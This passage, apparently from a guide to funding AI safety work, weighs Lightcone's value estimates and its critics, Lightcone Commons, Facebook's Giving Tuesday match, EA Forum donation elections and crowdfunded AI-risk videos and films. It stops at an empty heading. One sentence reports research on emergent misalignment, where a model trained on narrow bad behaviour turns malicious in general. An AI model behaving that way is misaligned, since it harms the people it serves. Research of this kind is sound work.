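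Lightcone's other estimates used the price of advertising. LessWrong receives about 20 million page views a year. Ads on those pages would earn about $40,000, but buying the same number of visits through ads, at $2 a click, would cost $40 million. Lightcone called this a sanity check, but its budget falls between two figures that differ by a factor of a thousand. The higher figure is relevant only if someone would pay $2 for a person to read a page of LessWrong, which is what the estimate is supposed to establish.

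Lightcone estimated the value of *AI 2027* by comparing the time people spent on the site with the time they spent on 80,000 Hours' work. By late 2025, people had spent 745,423 hours on the site that year, while 80,000 Hours reported 578,733 hours of engagement and had a budget of about $15 million. Lightcone reasoned that anyone who thinks 80,000 Hours is worth its budget should consider *AI 2027* worth at least $15 million. It claimed 30% of the credit, or $4.5 million, which was more than twice what it needed from donors for a year.

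The result depends heavily on the 30% share credited to Lightcone. The AI Futures team put that share closer to 15%, which would reduce Lightcone's part to $2.25 million, about equal to the budget. The two totals also overlap in subject, because much of the attention to 80,000 Hours came from its video about *AI 2027*. More importantly, an hour of attention may do good or harm. Lightcone assumed it did good but said this was not obvious. Habryka thought the timeline in *AI 2027* was too short and that one of the story's endings made the alignment problem look far too easy.

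Lightcone estimated the value of its venue, Lighthaven, from what clients were willing to pay. It asked regular clients for the highest price they would pay for their event, worked out what the event would cost Lightcone, and charged the midpoint. On average, clients valued their events at about twice Lightcone's cost and so paid about 1.5 times that cost, which makes the total value about 1.33 times revenue. Event revenue was $3.1 million, so the estimated value was about $4.1 million, above the $3.6 million that the venue cost.

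Clients who named a lower maximum paid less, so they had a reason to understate the value, and many raised their estimates after the event. Both would make the true figure higher. But most of these clients are nonprofits, so the estimate only shows that the venue is worth its cost to someone who thinks the clients' work is worth funding. It also applies an average from some regular clients to every event, although MATS, the biggest, has now decided to have its own space.

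### What Eli Rose added

Rose's comment on the 2024 drive was useful because he had inside knowledge of the surveys and was no longer deciding on a grant. He said he did not feel personally indebted to Lightcone and liked its atmosphere less than some other donors did. He thought its method broadly made sense and that people who shared its goals could reasonably consider Lightcone one of their best options.

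He also listed what the method missed. People who answered a survey about helpful influences had usually been helped, so the survey would rarely find anyone whom LessWrong had harmed or driven away. Open Philanthropy had asked about negative effects, but Rose doubted that this worked. Without LessWrong, the discussions might also have happened on another website, perhaps a better one.

Rose's most important point was that an additional dollar to Lightcone might do much less good than the average dollar. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so the site might do nearly as much good with a smaller staff. He guessed that the benefit of extra money falls off more steeply at Lightcone than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, although he called this "a very made-up number". If he is right, Lightcone could do about as much good per dollar as 80,000 Hours on average,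 but clearly less with each additional dollar. Against this, he noted that the staff had little slack and were taking large pay cuts, and that careful design can improve online discussion.

For donors who believed that Lightcone would close without $1.4 million, the average was the right figure only until the drive reached that amount, because until then they were collectively deciding whether to keep the whole organization. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, reasoned this way in the 2024 drive, when Lightcone needed about $3 million to avoid severe cuts. He thought that donations beyond that were probably less valuable than some other uses of the money. He gave $3,000, choosing the amount so that LessWrong would be reasonably well funded if all its users did the same.

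Greenblatt described this mainly as cooperation, since he had benefited from the site and thought its users should share the cost. Lightcone also asks people who have gained from its work to give something back. This is a good reason to donate even for someone who considers another charity more effective, but it justifies a smaller gift, more like a subscription than a share of their charitable budget.

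Lightcone also offered a T-shirt and a place on LessWrong's list of donors to people who gave over $1,000, and a plaque at Lighthaven to those who gave over $2,000. Donors who gave more than $20,000 could have a meeting room or gazebo there named after them. A donor known as Drethelin, who gave $150,000, had a garden named after them. These rewards cost Lightcone little and are worth most to people who already visit the campus, who also have the best reason to help pay for it.

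### Objections and replies

One reader of the 2024 appeal asked why the staff didn't halve their salaries. Lightcone was spending about $1.4 million on six people, or roughly $230,000 each. The reader thought this reasonable in normal times but not for an organisation that might go bankrupt, and suggested that it might also manage with fewer people. Lightcone replied that it paid roughly 70% of what its staff could earn in industry, and that the actual share had been falling because it hadn't given raises for some time.

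Halving salaries would have saved about $700,000 a year, but staff already giving up 30% of their market pay would have given up 65%. If several people had left, Lightcone could have lost much of what donors were trying to preserve. But the figure of 70% of market pay is Habryka's own estimate, and donors who earn less than $230,000 may reasonably find the request hard to accept.

The same reader thought that Lighthaven should charge its regular clients nearly the maximum they would pay, because those clients would lose their entire benefit if it closed. By Lightcone's figures, this could have raised up to a third more from them, but only if they didn't quote a lower maximum next time. Lightcone expected to raise its prices, but in 2025 it still based its estimates on an even split.

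Other people objected to funding Lightcone's projects together. One supporter considered LessWrong a clear success but thought it was becoming cluttered and doubted that more features would improve it. They asked whether donors could fund parts of the work separately. The supporter became more optimistic about the work after Habryka gave more details and they compared the current site with older versions. A harsher critic wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations. They would have recommended Lighthaven without hesitation, but suspected that LessWrong encouraged groupthink and drew writers away from independent blogs. If so, some of the growth in posts that Lightcone reported came at the expense of those blogs.

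Lightcone kept its forum and venue in one organisation. It argues that its small team of generalists is valuable because it can move between projects, as when a group of web developers built a conference venue. In November 2025 it ran Inkhaven, in which 41 writers stayed at Lighthaven and published every day. Their posts made up almost 30% of LessWrong's total for the month and averaged nearly twice as many points from readers as the others. A standalone forum or venue would have found such a programme harder to run, but this is one example, and it cost Lightcone about $50,000 after fees and sponsorship, mostly in lost rent.

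The published accounts partly meet the request to unbundle Lighthaven from Lightcone's other work, because donors can see how much money each uses. But donors still can't choose which one to fund. Both critics preferred that extra money go to Lighthaven, whereas in a normal year about four fifths of donations would go to the other work.

Mikhail Samin argued against donating to Lightcone, which quoted his summary among other opinions in its 2025 appeal. He had once given money to thank Lightcone for its venue, Lighthaven, and partly regretted it after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke at an event there. According to Samin, Habryka told him that Lightcone would also rent the venue to AI companies for recruiting, possibly at a higher price. Samin knew other donors who had thought they were supporting a place that worked against the race to build powerful AI, and who now regretted their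 gifts.

Lightcone describes its platforms as "opinionatedly neutral", meaning that people with strong disagreements can use them. Charging AI companies more would also reduce what Lighthaven needed from donors. But someone who gives because Lightcone warns about these companies has a reasonable complaint if the gift helps keep open a building where those companies recruit. Samin reported only a policy and one event, so it was still unclear how often this would happen.

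Samin's other main charge was about how Habryka handled information about another organisation's plans. Samin had shared it with him, hoping the two groups would coordinate, and immediately afterwards asked him not to use it in other ways. Habryka replied a week later that he had already told some people and was not bound by a condition he hadn't accepted in advance, though he would not make the information public. Samin concluded that it was not safe to confide in Habryka. He did not name the organisation or describe its plans, so readers could not judge how much harm this did. One reader, who also advised against giving to Lightcone, found the account too vague to follow.

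Samin also thought that running LessWrong should cost much less. Lightcone spends over $1 million a year on it. The strongest justification for this spending is moderation, because the number of posts submitted more than tripled in 2025 and many were AI-generated. New tools reduced the time moderators spent on them by about 40%. The rewrite of the site's underlying code, which took eight months of staff time, is easier to question. It made the site faster, but some Lightcone staff disagreed with the decision.

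Favourable opinions of Lightcone also need some discounting, because most people who know it well enough to assess it have used its forum, attended its events or worked with its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of SFF's evaluators, named Lightcone his top choice among all the charities he considered. He disclosed that he knew everyone involved and sat on the board of CFAR, once Lightcone's parent organisation.

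### Lightcone Commons

In the 2025 appeal, Habryka predicted that employees of the AI company Anthropic would soon be trying to give away billions of dollars a year. He estimated a roughly 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026, and expected staff to have chances to sell their shares either way. He considered Lightcone an awkward choice to help distribute this money because it often criticized AI companies, but he saw nobody else preparing to do it well.

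In July 2026 Lightcone launched Lightcone Commons, a platform for people and foundations that give away at least $100,000 a year. It uses a version of SFF's S-Process, which Lightcone had helped build. Each funder ranks the projects they want to support and says how much they would give each one before moving to the next. Funders who don't want to study applications can rank evaluators instead and let them choose.

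When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose one funder is giving away $10 million and would put up to $100,000 into a project, and another is giving away $5 million and would put in up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. This reduces the temptation to wait for somebody else to pay, which Lightcone Commons considers one of the main problems in philanthropy.

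Lightcone expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders put in another $10 million. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Two anonymous donors promised at least $5 million between them. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund promised about $2 million each. By then the AI Risk Mitigation Fund had become a Lightcone project, though Caleb Parikh still helped lead it.

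Moskovitz's participation is surprising because his foundation's withdrawal had cut off Lightcone's largest source of grants. Using Lightcone's platform doesn't mean he supports its forum, and he keeps full control over where his money goes. But funders pay 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators who guide their grants. On $5 million, the standard fee would give Lightcone $150,000.

The platform's fees could eventually bring in more than the drives. A $20 million round would bring in up to $600,000, and four such rounds a year up to $2.4 million, more than the $2 million Lightcone had asked the public for. Net income will be lower, because large funders get a discount and the platform needs staff. A single round of Lightspeed Grants had taken about eight months of staff time, plus $20,000 for each of five evaluators. Habryka had also felt uncomfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants for Lightcone's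 own work, and the same conflict would arise if Lightcone applied for grants on the platform, where he is both operator and evaluator.

Unlike SFF, the Commons gives no scoring boost to charities that ask for a match, and its evaluators decide for themselves whether a match would make a grant more useful. Habryka doesn't expect many applicants to ask for one. If more of Tallinn's giving moves to the Commons, charities will have less reason to risk their grants to offer donors a match.

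Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and Lightcone planned to announce the results around 23 October. By mid-November it had settled the grants and published a report on the round. Lightcone Commons was also accepting applications through *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, a route sponsored by the nonprofit Ought that also enters applicants in the general round. When he joined as an evaluator, Zvi (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the next general round was due to finish in January 2027. He expected a good deal of new money from people selling shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

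On 1 December, Zvi's *Giving Tuesday* (2026) replaced his usual guide to nonprofits with advice focused on the Commons. Lightcone did not appear to have opened a public drive for 2027 by then, but its 2025 appeal also went out after the end of November.

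## Giving-season matches, votes and shared appeals

MIRI and Lightcone each asked the public to support one organisation. Other giving-season efforts bring many small donors together and let them choose between charities, usually only a minority of which are AI safety groups. The most elaborate effort was a volunteer project to win matching money from Facebook.

### Facebook's Giving Tuesday match

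Facebook began matching donations on Giving Tuesday in 2016. Almost any US charity could benefit, as long as its donors gave through Facebook. The match opened at 8 a.m. Eastern time (5 a.m. in California), and Facebook matched donations dollar for dollar until its money ran out. From 2019 it matched at most $20,000 per donor and $100,000 per charity. Gleit (2019), in *Kicking Off Giving Season on Facebook and Instagram*, explained that the caps were meant to "help as many causes as possible".

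Avi Norowitz and five other volunteers from the EA community had less than a week to prepare for Facebook's 2017 match. About 180 people pledged money or created fundraising pages on a shared spreadsheet. The match ran out in 86 seconds, faster than Norowitz had expected, and Facebook matched only 13% of what the group gave. After that, the project, called EA Giving Tuesday, concentrated on speed.

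| Year | What Facebook offered | How long the full match lasted | EA donors gave | Facebook added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2 million at 1:1 | 86 seconds | $379,000 | $48,000 |
| 2018 | $7 million at 1:1 | about 15 seconds | $719,000 | $469,000 |
| 2019 | $7 million at 1:1 | 14 seconds | $1.1 million | $563,000 |
| 2020 | $2 million at 1:1, then $5 million at 10% | 2 seconds | $1.6 million | $412,000 |

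American donors could give at most $2,499 at a time, so anyone who wanted the full $20,000 had to prepare eight browser tabs and click through them as fast as possible. MIRI advised its supporters to synchronise their clocks and test their credit cards beforehand. It cited a donor who had made eight gifts in 21 seconds in 2018, five of which Facebook matched.

Facebook decided which gifts to match by when it processed the payment, which could be several seconds after the donor clicked. In 2019 the match lasted 14 seconds by processing time, but EA Giving Tuesday estimated that most people who clicked after the first seven seconds got no match. About half an hour before the match began, Facebook also lowered the limit on single gifts, which made the volunteers' instructions for large donors useless. People had pledged $1.3 million that year and gave $1.1 million.

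The volunteers were better prepared in 2020. They built a simulator for practising the clicks and kept testing Facebook's payment system until the match opened. But Facebook had cut the pool for full matches to $2 million, and only payments it processed in the first two seconds qualified. The organisers estimated that about one dollar in six from EA donors was fully matched, and nearly all the rest received a 10% match.

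EA Giving Tuesday (2021) put the total for the four years at $1.49 million. *EA Giving Tuesday will likely hibernate in 2022* (Jamer, 2022) reported that the total had passed $1.9 million by August 2022, so the 2021 match must have brought in roughly $400,000.

Most of this money went to other causes. In 2017, animal charities received 42% of the group's donations and global poverty charities 33%. MIRI still received more from the group than any other single charity, and Facebook added $11,372. MIRI won $40,072 in 2018, probably including about $25,000 through a page that the volunteers didn't run, and $45,915 in 2019, when it had hoped for the full $100,000. The three-year total of about $97,000 was useful but small compared with drives that raised $600,000 or more. MIRI also took part in 2021, when it told supporters it would not run a formal drive.

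The match was worth much more to donors than most. Facebook's users gave $45 million on Giving Tuesday in 2017, so without the EA donors, other people's gifts would have used up the $2 million in matching funds, and that money would have gone to a broad mix of American charities. A donor who thought the average charity did a tenth as much good per dollar as MIRI could count a matched $1,000 gift to MIRI as worth about $1,900. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's match for the LTFF drew on money that would probably have gone to similar projects.

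Other charities lost whatever matching funds the EA donors won. In 2020 EA donors gave about 1% of the $135 million that people donated through Facebook and Instagram, but captured an estimated 14% of the full match. They did this by preparing in advance and clicking quickly, which isn't quite what Facebook's caps were meant to encourage. The organisers left "Giving Tuesday" out of their Facebook group's name because the phrase had attracted people raising money for charities the organisers didn't consider highly effective. The effort was good for the world only if the organisers were right about which charities were better, though the same is true of any attempt to direct a fixed pot of money. Facebook seems not to have minded, since it featured the 2017 effort in a white paper.

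The organisers spent an estimated 330 hours on the 2018 match, winning about $1,400 per hour, not counting the time of donors and other helpers. The match may also have led people to give more. Donors told EA Giving Tuesday that they would not otherwise have made 12% of their donations in 2018 or 2019, though the organisers considered this figure highly uncertain. In 2020, about 2% of the donors who answered the project's survey had picked a charity they thought less effective, and 17% had lost some tax benefit.

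The project ended when Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped matching one-off gifts in November 2022. Rethink Charity, which had housed the project, had needed to hand it over that year, and Giving What We Can had agreed to run a smaller version with One for the World, another group that promotes effective giving. Meta's *New Way to Support Nonprofits This Giving Season* (2022) offered a match of up to $100 to people who started a monthly donation, payable after the second month. Someone who gave a charity $100 twice would therefore bring in $100 more, a 50% match on a small sum.

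A former organiser, William Kiely, thought at first that EA donors might still win over $100,000. He then checked the times of 11 monthly payments and found that the second payment could go through at any point in a window of about seven hours. Donors who signed up in the first second could therefore lose to people who signed up hours later. He gave up on the idea, and in February 2023 EA Giving Tuesday (2023) announced that the project would hibernate, which it was still doing that November.

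### Votes on the EA Forum

Several people were sorry to lose a day when the community gave together. In late 2023 the EA Forum started another shared event, the Donation Election, with far less money. Forum users give to a common fund and vote on charities, and the top three share the money.

In 2025, only people who already had an account when the organisers announced the election could vote, which kept people from opening extra accounts to vote. A charity could stand if it had published a post that November about how it would use more money. It also had to be registered as a charity in the US or UK, or have a sponsor that was. Voting ran from 24 November to 7 December.

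| Year | Voters | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | Rethink Priorities ($12,848), Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for new charities ($11,351), EA Animal Welfare Fund ($10,657) |
| 2024 | 485 | Rethink Priorities, EA Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project |
| 2025 | 314 | EA Animal Welfare Fund ($6,694), Shrimp Welfare Project ($4,260), Against Malaria Foundation ($4,260) |

Voters rank the charities, and each ballot first counts for the voter's top choice. The charity with the fewest ballots then drops out, and each of its ballots moves to that voter's next remaining choice. This repeats until three charities are left, and they divide the fund according to how many ballots each holds.

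*Donation Election 2025 Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) reports three payments totalling $15,213, of which the Animal Welfare Fund received 44% and the other two recipients 28% each. If all 314 ballots had lasted to the final round, the count would have been roughly 138, 88 and 88. The real numbers were probably a little lower, because a ballot stops counting once every charity on it has been eliminated.

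No group that works mainly on AI safety has won a share in any of the three years, although Rethink Priorities does some research on AI among other causes. In 2025, 79 ballots would have guaranteed a share, because a charity with more than a quarter of the ballots can't be in last place when four remain. No AI safety entrant reached that number, even with the ballots it picked up from others. Still, 79 or more voters may have put AI safety first, because some may have ranked only one AI safety group, and their ballots would not have helped the remaining groups.

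A commenter on *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) disliked the method for a related reason. Each round counts only each voter's top remaining choice, so a charity that every voter ranked second would start with no votes and drop out immediately. When the commenter recounted the 2024 votes using all the rankings, the same three charities won, but in a different order and with different shares. The organisers also showed a live leaderboard in 2025 and accepted that people might use it to vote tactically.

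The sums are small. The 2025 fund was about $48 per voter, down from about $102 in 2023. The Animal Welfare Fund had told voters that it could use another $11.6 million in 2026, and the election supplied about 0.06% of that. The Forum promotes the winners afterwards, and the publicity may help them more than the money.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum, matched the first $5,000 of gifts in 2025. If donors claimed the full match, the 44 people who gave contributed about $10,200 between them. In *Donation Election Fund*, the organisers warned that donors would probably reach the limit quickly whatever any one person did. They suggested treating the match as a sign that they took the fund seriously, and possibly as a way to move some of the Centre's own money to projects that users had chosen.

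Donors who mainly cared about AI safety had little reason to give to the fund. Of a $1,000 gift in 2025, $440 would have gone to the Animal Welfare Fund and $280 to each of the other two winners. It made more sense to vote and give the money directly to an AI safety group.

### What charities would do with more money

The requirement to post before the election is probably more useful to AI safety donors than the election itself. For a week each November, charities explain on the Forum what extra donations would pay for. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, which houses about 20 people doing research or starting projects, needed at least £30,000 to repair its roof and wanted £270,000 for all of 2026. MATS, the mentoring programme that had been Lighthaven's largest client, was already "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but asked in the thread *What would your organisation do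 with extra funding* for money to add a third round of fellowships in autumn 2026.

The roof is an unusually clear case, because £30,000 either pays for the repair or doesn't. The effect of a gift to a research group is much harder to describe. In its 2025 appeal, Forethought said that $2.4 million would let it keep to its basic budget until June 2027, six months longer than it already could, and that $3.9 million would also let it expand.

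The expansion would raise spending in 2026 from $4.1 million to $5.1 million and staff from about 13 to 16. The other $500,000 of the difference would cover the higher spending in the first half of 2027. Each additional person would therefore cost about $320,000 a year, though some of this would pay for fellowships and events. Forethought was hiring and planned to take on at least three researchers to work on topics such as how to stop someone using AI to stage a coup and what character AI systems should have.

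Forethought told donors that additional money would let it hire more people, but about three fifths of the $3.9 million would go towards covering its basic budget for longer. A gift could lead to a hire in early 2026 if Forethought was confident of finding money for the following year. Otherwise, the first $2.4 million would mostly keep it running for longer. It is unclear from the appeal how confident Forethought was.

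Forethought also had endorsements from Longview and Coefficient Giving, which were recommending it to wealthy donors. The endorsements are a good sign of quality, but those donors might have covered the gap anyway, in which case a small gift would mainly have saved them money. The appeal seems to have been aimed at wealthy donors as much as at the public, since it included a preferred method for gifts above $100,000.

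The Center on Long-Term Risk was asking for much less, $400,000. It tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI, those involving suffering on an enormous scale. Some of its research is on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave maliciously in general. The center helped with the original paper on this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published follow-up work. It also studies how to keep conflicts between powerful AI systems from becoming catastrophic.

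Center on Long-Term Risk made the appeal after a year in which it had lost its executive director in January and its research director in August, and had put much of its community work aside. It now wanted to hire one to three researchers for its experiments, another for strategy, and a community coordinator. Spending the whole $400,000 on these three to five people would allow $80,000 to $133,000 each and leave nothing for the twelve months of reserves it also wanted, so it was presumably counting on other income for some of the cost. Donors could judge the published experiments, but much of the strategy research was not public, so they had to take its value on trust, as MIRI's donors did.

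Small donors who don't want to compare such appeals can leave the choice to Longview through its Emerging Challenges Fund, which Giving What We Can compared with the LTFF in 2023. Longview reported that 2,171 people gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690, compared with over $5,000 in MIRI's December drive. Few public appeals for AI safety have probably drawn so many donors, and the total was more than the LTFF gave away that year.

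Longview made six grants from the money. Some went to groups working on AI policy in the US and Europe, on training people for government and on talks between the US and China about AI and weapons. Others paid for research on what AI systems can do, including whether they could help someone build a biological weapon.

The public fund made up only about 3% of the more than $50 million that Longview directed in 2025. Longview's private funds for larger donors support riskier or confidential projects, because only the donors see the reports. Small donors therefore get Longview's judgment on projects it can describe in public. That seems reasonable for people who have no other way to check the grants, but it gives them less chance of backing an unusual project that larger funders have missed.

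### Zvi Mowshowitz's guide

Mowshowitz published a long annotated list of nonprofits for donors who wanted to choose for themselves. He had reviewed applications for SFF in 2021, 2024 and 2025, and he based the list on what he learned in the last two rounds. The second edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025), came with a website where readers could sort organisations by mission, funding need or his confidence in them. He marked the ones he thought most suitable for modest gifts from people who shared their aims.

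He acknowledged that he hadn't had time to investigate every promising application and had relied heavily on rules of thumb. He gave low priority to groups that train new people for the field, partly because he expected other evaluators to favour them. He also left organisations out of the guide without saying so if he thought they were a poor use of additional money or that his full opinion wouldn't help them. A charity could therefore be missing because he disapproved of it, had never looked at it, or had removed it at its own request.

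Donors who followed the guide were relying on some of the same judgments that had shaped SFF's grants. His evaluations had helped decide MIRI's matching award, for example. If he was wrong about a group, the same mistake could misdirect both SFF's money and his readers'. Readers benefited from his vetting, but a second recommendation from him was not independent evidence.

His own advice partly argued against using the list. He warned that the best easily understood opportunities have probably been funded already, so those still asking may be the ones other funders judged less good. He thought small donors do better when they know something the large funders don't, such as a talented person in their own circle who needs money. This makes sense, but most people don't know anyone like that in AI safety. His more practical advice for them was to spend only as much time on research as the size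 of the gift deserved, and not to let the search for the best charity stop them giving.

He also disagreed with donors who consider only what their next dollar will do. In late 2025, a donor who strictly applied this test would have favoured Lightcone over MIRI because Lightcone was closer to shutting down. If everyone did this, he argued, charities would gain by putting their best work at risk, while those that saved carefully would lose donations. But a donor who ignores the question altogether may fund work that would have happened anyway. His argument is strongest as a reason not to give a charity less just because it has reserves.

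Zvi (2026) explained in his Giving Tuesday post that he hadn't had time to update the guide, so there is no 2026 edition. The post opens with an appeal for Balsa Research, the small nonprofit he founded, which is trying to repeal the Jones Act, a law that restricts shipping between American ports. Balsa wants $650,000 but receives about $100,000 in a typical year. It said $250,000 would keep it running much as it is, and listed the cost of each further hire.

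For AI safety, he directed readers to Lightcone Commons, which is closed to small donors, and to a shorter set of top choices. Someone with $1,000 to give in December 2026 can still use those choices or last year's guide, though many of the funding gaps in the guide will have changed.

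## Crowdfunding and subscriptions for people who explain AI risk

Zvi Mowshowitz thought small donors do best when they know something large funders don't. Someone who has watched a YouTube channel about AI risk for a year is in that position, because they have seen the kind of work their money would pay for. MIRI can pay for its book and media work from a budget of several million dollars, but many people who explain AI risk to the public work alone or with one or two helpers and ask their audience to cover the costs. These appeals often have no end date.

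### Monthly pledges and project pages

Patreon supporters pledge a monthly sum to a creator and can cancel at any time. Within 18 months of the site's launch in 2013, 125,000 supporters were paying creators about $1 million a month, or $8 each, according to Backlinko, a marketing website. In about 2023, Patreon kept 5%, 8% or 12% of the money, depending on the creator's plan, plus payment processing fees, according to Skillademia, an online learning site. The rates may have changed since.

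Paid newsletters work similarly, though readers usually get extra articles for their money. Pledges like these can give a creator something close to a wage, whereas an organisation that runs a yearly drive has to win its donors back each winter. But monthly supporters see no target or deadline and may not know whether the creator still needs the money.

Manifund, a platform for small public grants, suits projects with a fixed cost. A creator posts a page with a minimum and a larger funding goal. Donors pay only if pledges reach the minimum, so someone who pledges the first $500 to a film doesn't risk paying for one that never raises enough to start. Manifund is also a registered charity, so it can accept tax-deductible gifts for people who have no charity of their own.

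Manifund is less convenient for regular support. One viewer of the YouTube show *Doom Debates* wanted to give $50 to $100 a month, but the only recurring payment its host could accept was a $10 newsletter subscription. A Canadian supporter complained of losing 4% to 6% of his gift to card fees.

### Robert Miles and Rational Animations

Robert Miles has made videos about technical AI safety for about ten years, on his own YouTube channel and as a guest on Computerphile, a computer science channel. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he thanked his Patreon supporters and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for the freedom to "make good quality work" instead of chasing views.

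Miles paid for his early videos himself. He remembers first asking for money in about 2018 and getting roughly $40,000 for a year. In September 2025 he estimated that he had received about $300,000 in all, in a comment on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), a study by Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's regrantors, and Austin Chen of Manifund. Abramovitch had found the same sum in LTFF grants alone, over three years. Caleb Parikh of the LTFF added that some of its money had paid for other projects that Miles started or supported. None of them gave a separate figure for Patreon, so it is unclear how much came from viewers and how much from grants.

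Rational Animations, a studio that makes animated videos about AI and ideas from the EA community, relied almost entirely on grants. Open Philanthropy gave it $285,000 in November 2021 and another $1 million in May 2023. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) records the largest grant, €1,370,000 (about $1.5 million) over two years, made in February 2024. Abramovitch also found $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, and the studio later confirmed to him that its grants totaled $4,395,132. Open Philanthropy's three grants came to $2.78 million, or about 63% of that total.

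A studio of that size would be hard to run on pledges. Replacing the grants would take more than 9,000 supporters paying $8 a month for five years.

### Doom Debates

Liron Shapira, a startup founder, has hosted *Doom Debates* since 2024, a show where he interviews and argues with guests about whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity. The show costs $150,000 a year. His producer, Ori Nagel, receives a salary of $120,000, and the rest pays for interns and other outside help. Shapira has taken no pay and has promised to take none through 2027.

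In August 2026 he asked viewers for $50,000 to keep the show going at the same pace until the end of the year. At that point 70 viewers had given just over $200,000 in all, according to Shapira, in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* One person then gave the whole $50,000. By early September the total was above $250,000, and Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, its Manifund page, listed the donors by the size of their gifts:

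| Size of gift | Viewers |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 |
| $20,000 | 1 |
| $15,000 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 1 |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | 22 |
| $10 to $500 | 52 |

Shapira accurately calls the show "almost 100% viewer funded", but one donor supplied between half and three quarters of the money. The ranges in the table imply a total between about $268,000 and $381,000. The 52 smallest donors together gave at most $26,000, or 9% of the total. In MIRI's 2017 drive, the largest donor gave 30%.

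Newsletter subscriptions bring in $4,700 a year, equivalent to about 40 people paying $10 a month, and YouTube advertising adds about $5,000. Together they cover less than 7% of the budget. Shapira would need 1,250 subscribers to fund the show with $10 monthly subscriptions alone.

*Doom Debates* had $50,000 left in the bank in September, exactly four months' spending, and still had to raise the money for 2027. When a donor asked what would happen if it didn't, Shapira said he would carry on alone, with fewer and worse episodes and less prominent guests. A gift therefore mostly pays for a producer, and the show would probably survive without it. That makes the request less urgent than Lightcone's but easier to evaluate, since viewers can decide whether the better episodes are worth $150,000 a year.

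### Two films on Manifund

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Michaël Trazzi, who runs a podcast and YouTube channel called The Inside View, had interviewed people on both sides for a documentary. He asked for $35,000 to finish it in ten weeks, or $55,000 to finish it in six.

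Manifund recommended the film to small donors when it had raised $16,000, of which $10,000 came from the person who wrote the recommendation. Another donor eventually gave $23,140 in four payments, according to Manifund, so two people supplied more than a quarter of the $119,000 that the page raised. The Future of Life Institute gave $20,000, and about $4,000 came from a regrantor's gift to another of Trazzi's projects.

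The film took 27 weeks and cost $157,000. Trazzi's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem* on Manifund explains what went wrong. He rushed a rough cut for a conference in November, using software he later abandoned. Through January he could afford only one editor, who was also affected by the Los Angeles wildfires. In February, with more money, he had seven people working full-time. He then spent most of April waiting for newspapers and magazines to decide whether to publish the film, and none did.

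Manifund's minimum protects donors from a project that never starts, but it didn't help here, because the project started and then needed almost three times the higher budget. Raising money in stages caused delays, because Trazzi couldn't hire people until the next gifts came in. He now thinks he should have had a realistic budget, a full team and a distributor before he began. The project cost $14,000 more than it raised, and that shortfall is about what he paid himself for the 27 weeks.

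The campaign for *Making God*, a feature-length documentary on AI risk, sought $293,046, including £87,000 for a camera and sound crew and £41,000 for equipment, according to Manifund. The producer's page showed $198,624 raised, or 68% of the goal (Axiotes, 2025).

The table compares the five cases. The Manifund totals for the films may include money from regrantors as well as the public, so they are upper limits on what ordinary donors gave. A dash marks missing information.

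| | Cost | From individuals | From institutional grants | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | – | Patreon, amount unclear | about $300,000 | own money at first |
| Rational Animations, to 2025 | at least $4.4 million | – | $4.4 million | – |
| *Doom Debates*, since 2024 | now $150,000 a year | over $250,000 from 78 people | none | about $10,000 a year |
| SB 1047 film | $157,000 | up to $119,000 (76%) | about $24,000 (15%) | $14,000 unfunded |
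| *Making God* | $293,046 planned | up to $198,624 (68%) | – | – |

### How much attention a dollar buys

Abramovitch and Chen wanted something like GiveWell for AI safety, with public estimates of what each group achieves per dollar. They started with YouTube because its numbers are the easiest to get. Abramovitch estimated how long people had spent watching each channel, weighted the time for quality, and divided by what the channel had cost:

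Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person from the whole world scores 1, and Abramovitch gave higher scores to viewers with money, influence or a career choice ahead of them. Qf measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average Miles video. If you would swap two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is 0.5. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the message agrees with the scorer's views.

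A commenter did the calculation without the weights for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence with 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people watched about 4.56 million minutes in total. The film had won a $20,000 prize, and if that covered its cost, that is 228 minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch counted unpaid work as a cost, at the rate the creator would normally charge, so that creators who took no salary would not look more efficient. He subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from the costs. By this measure a good channel produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He compared this with paying strangers the global average wage to watch (10 minutes per dollar), promoting existing videos on YouTube (about 8), and a Super Bowl advertisement (about 8, or 24 if American viewers count three times as much). The figures for these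 alternatives exclude the cost of making the video.

The best results came from two channels that earned money, AI Species and the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. Rational Animations ranked eighth, whether or not the results were weighted, because it had spent more than all the others combined. *Doom Debates* ranked third from the bottom.

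### Objections from the people he ranked

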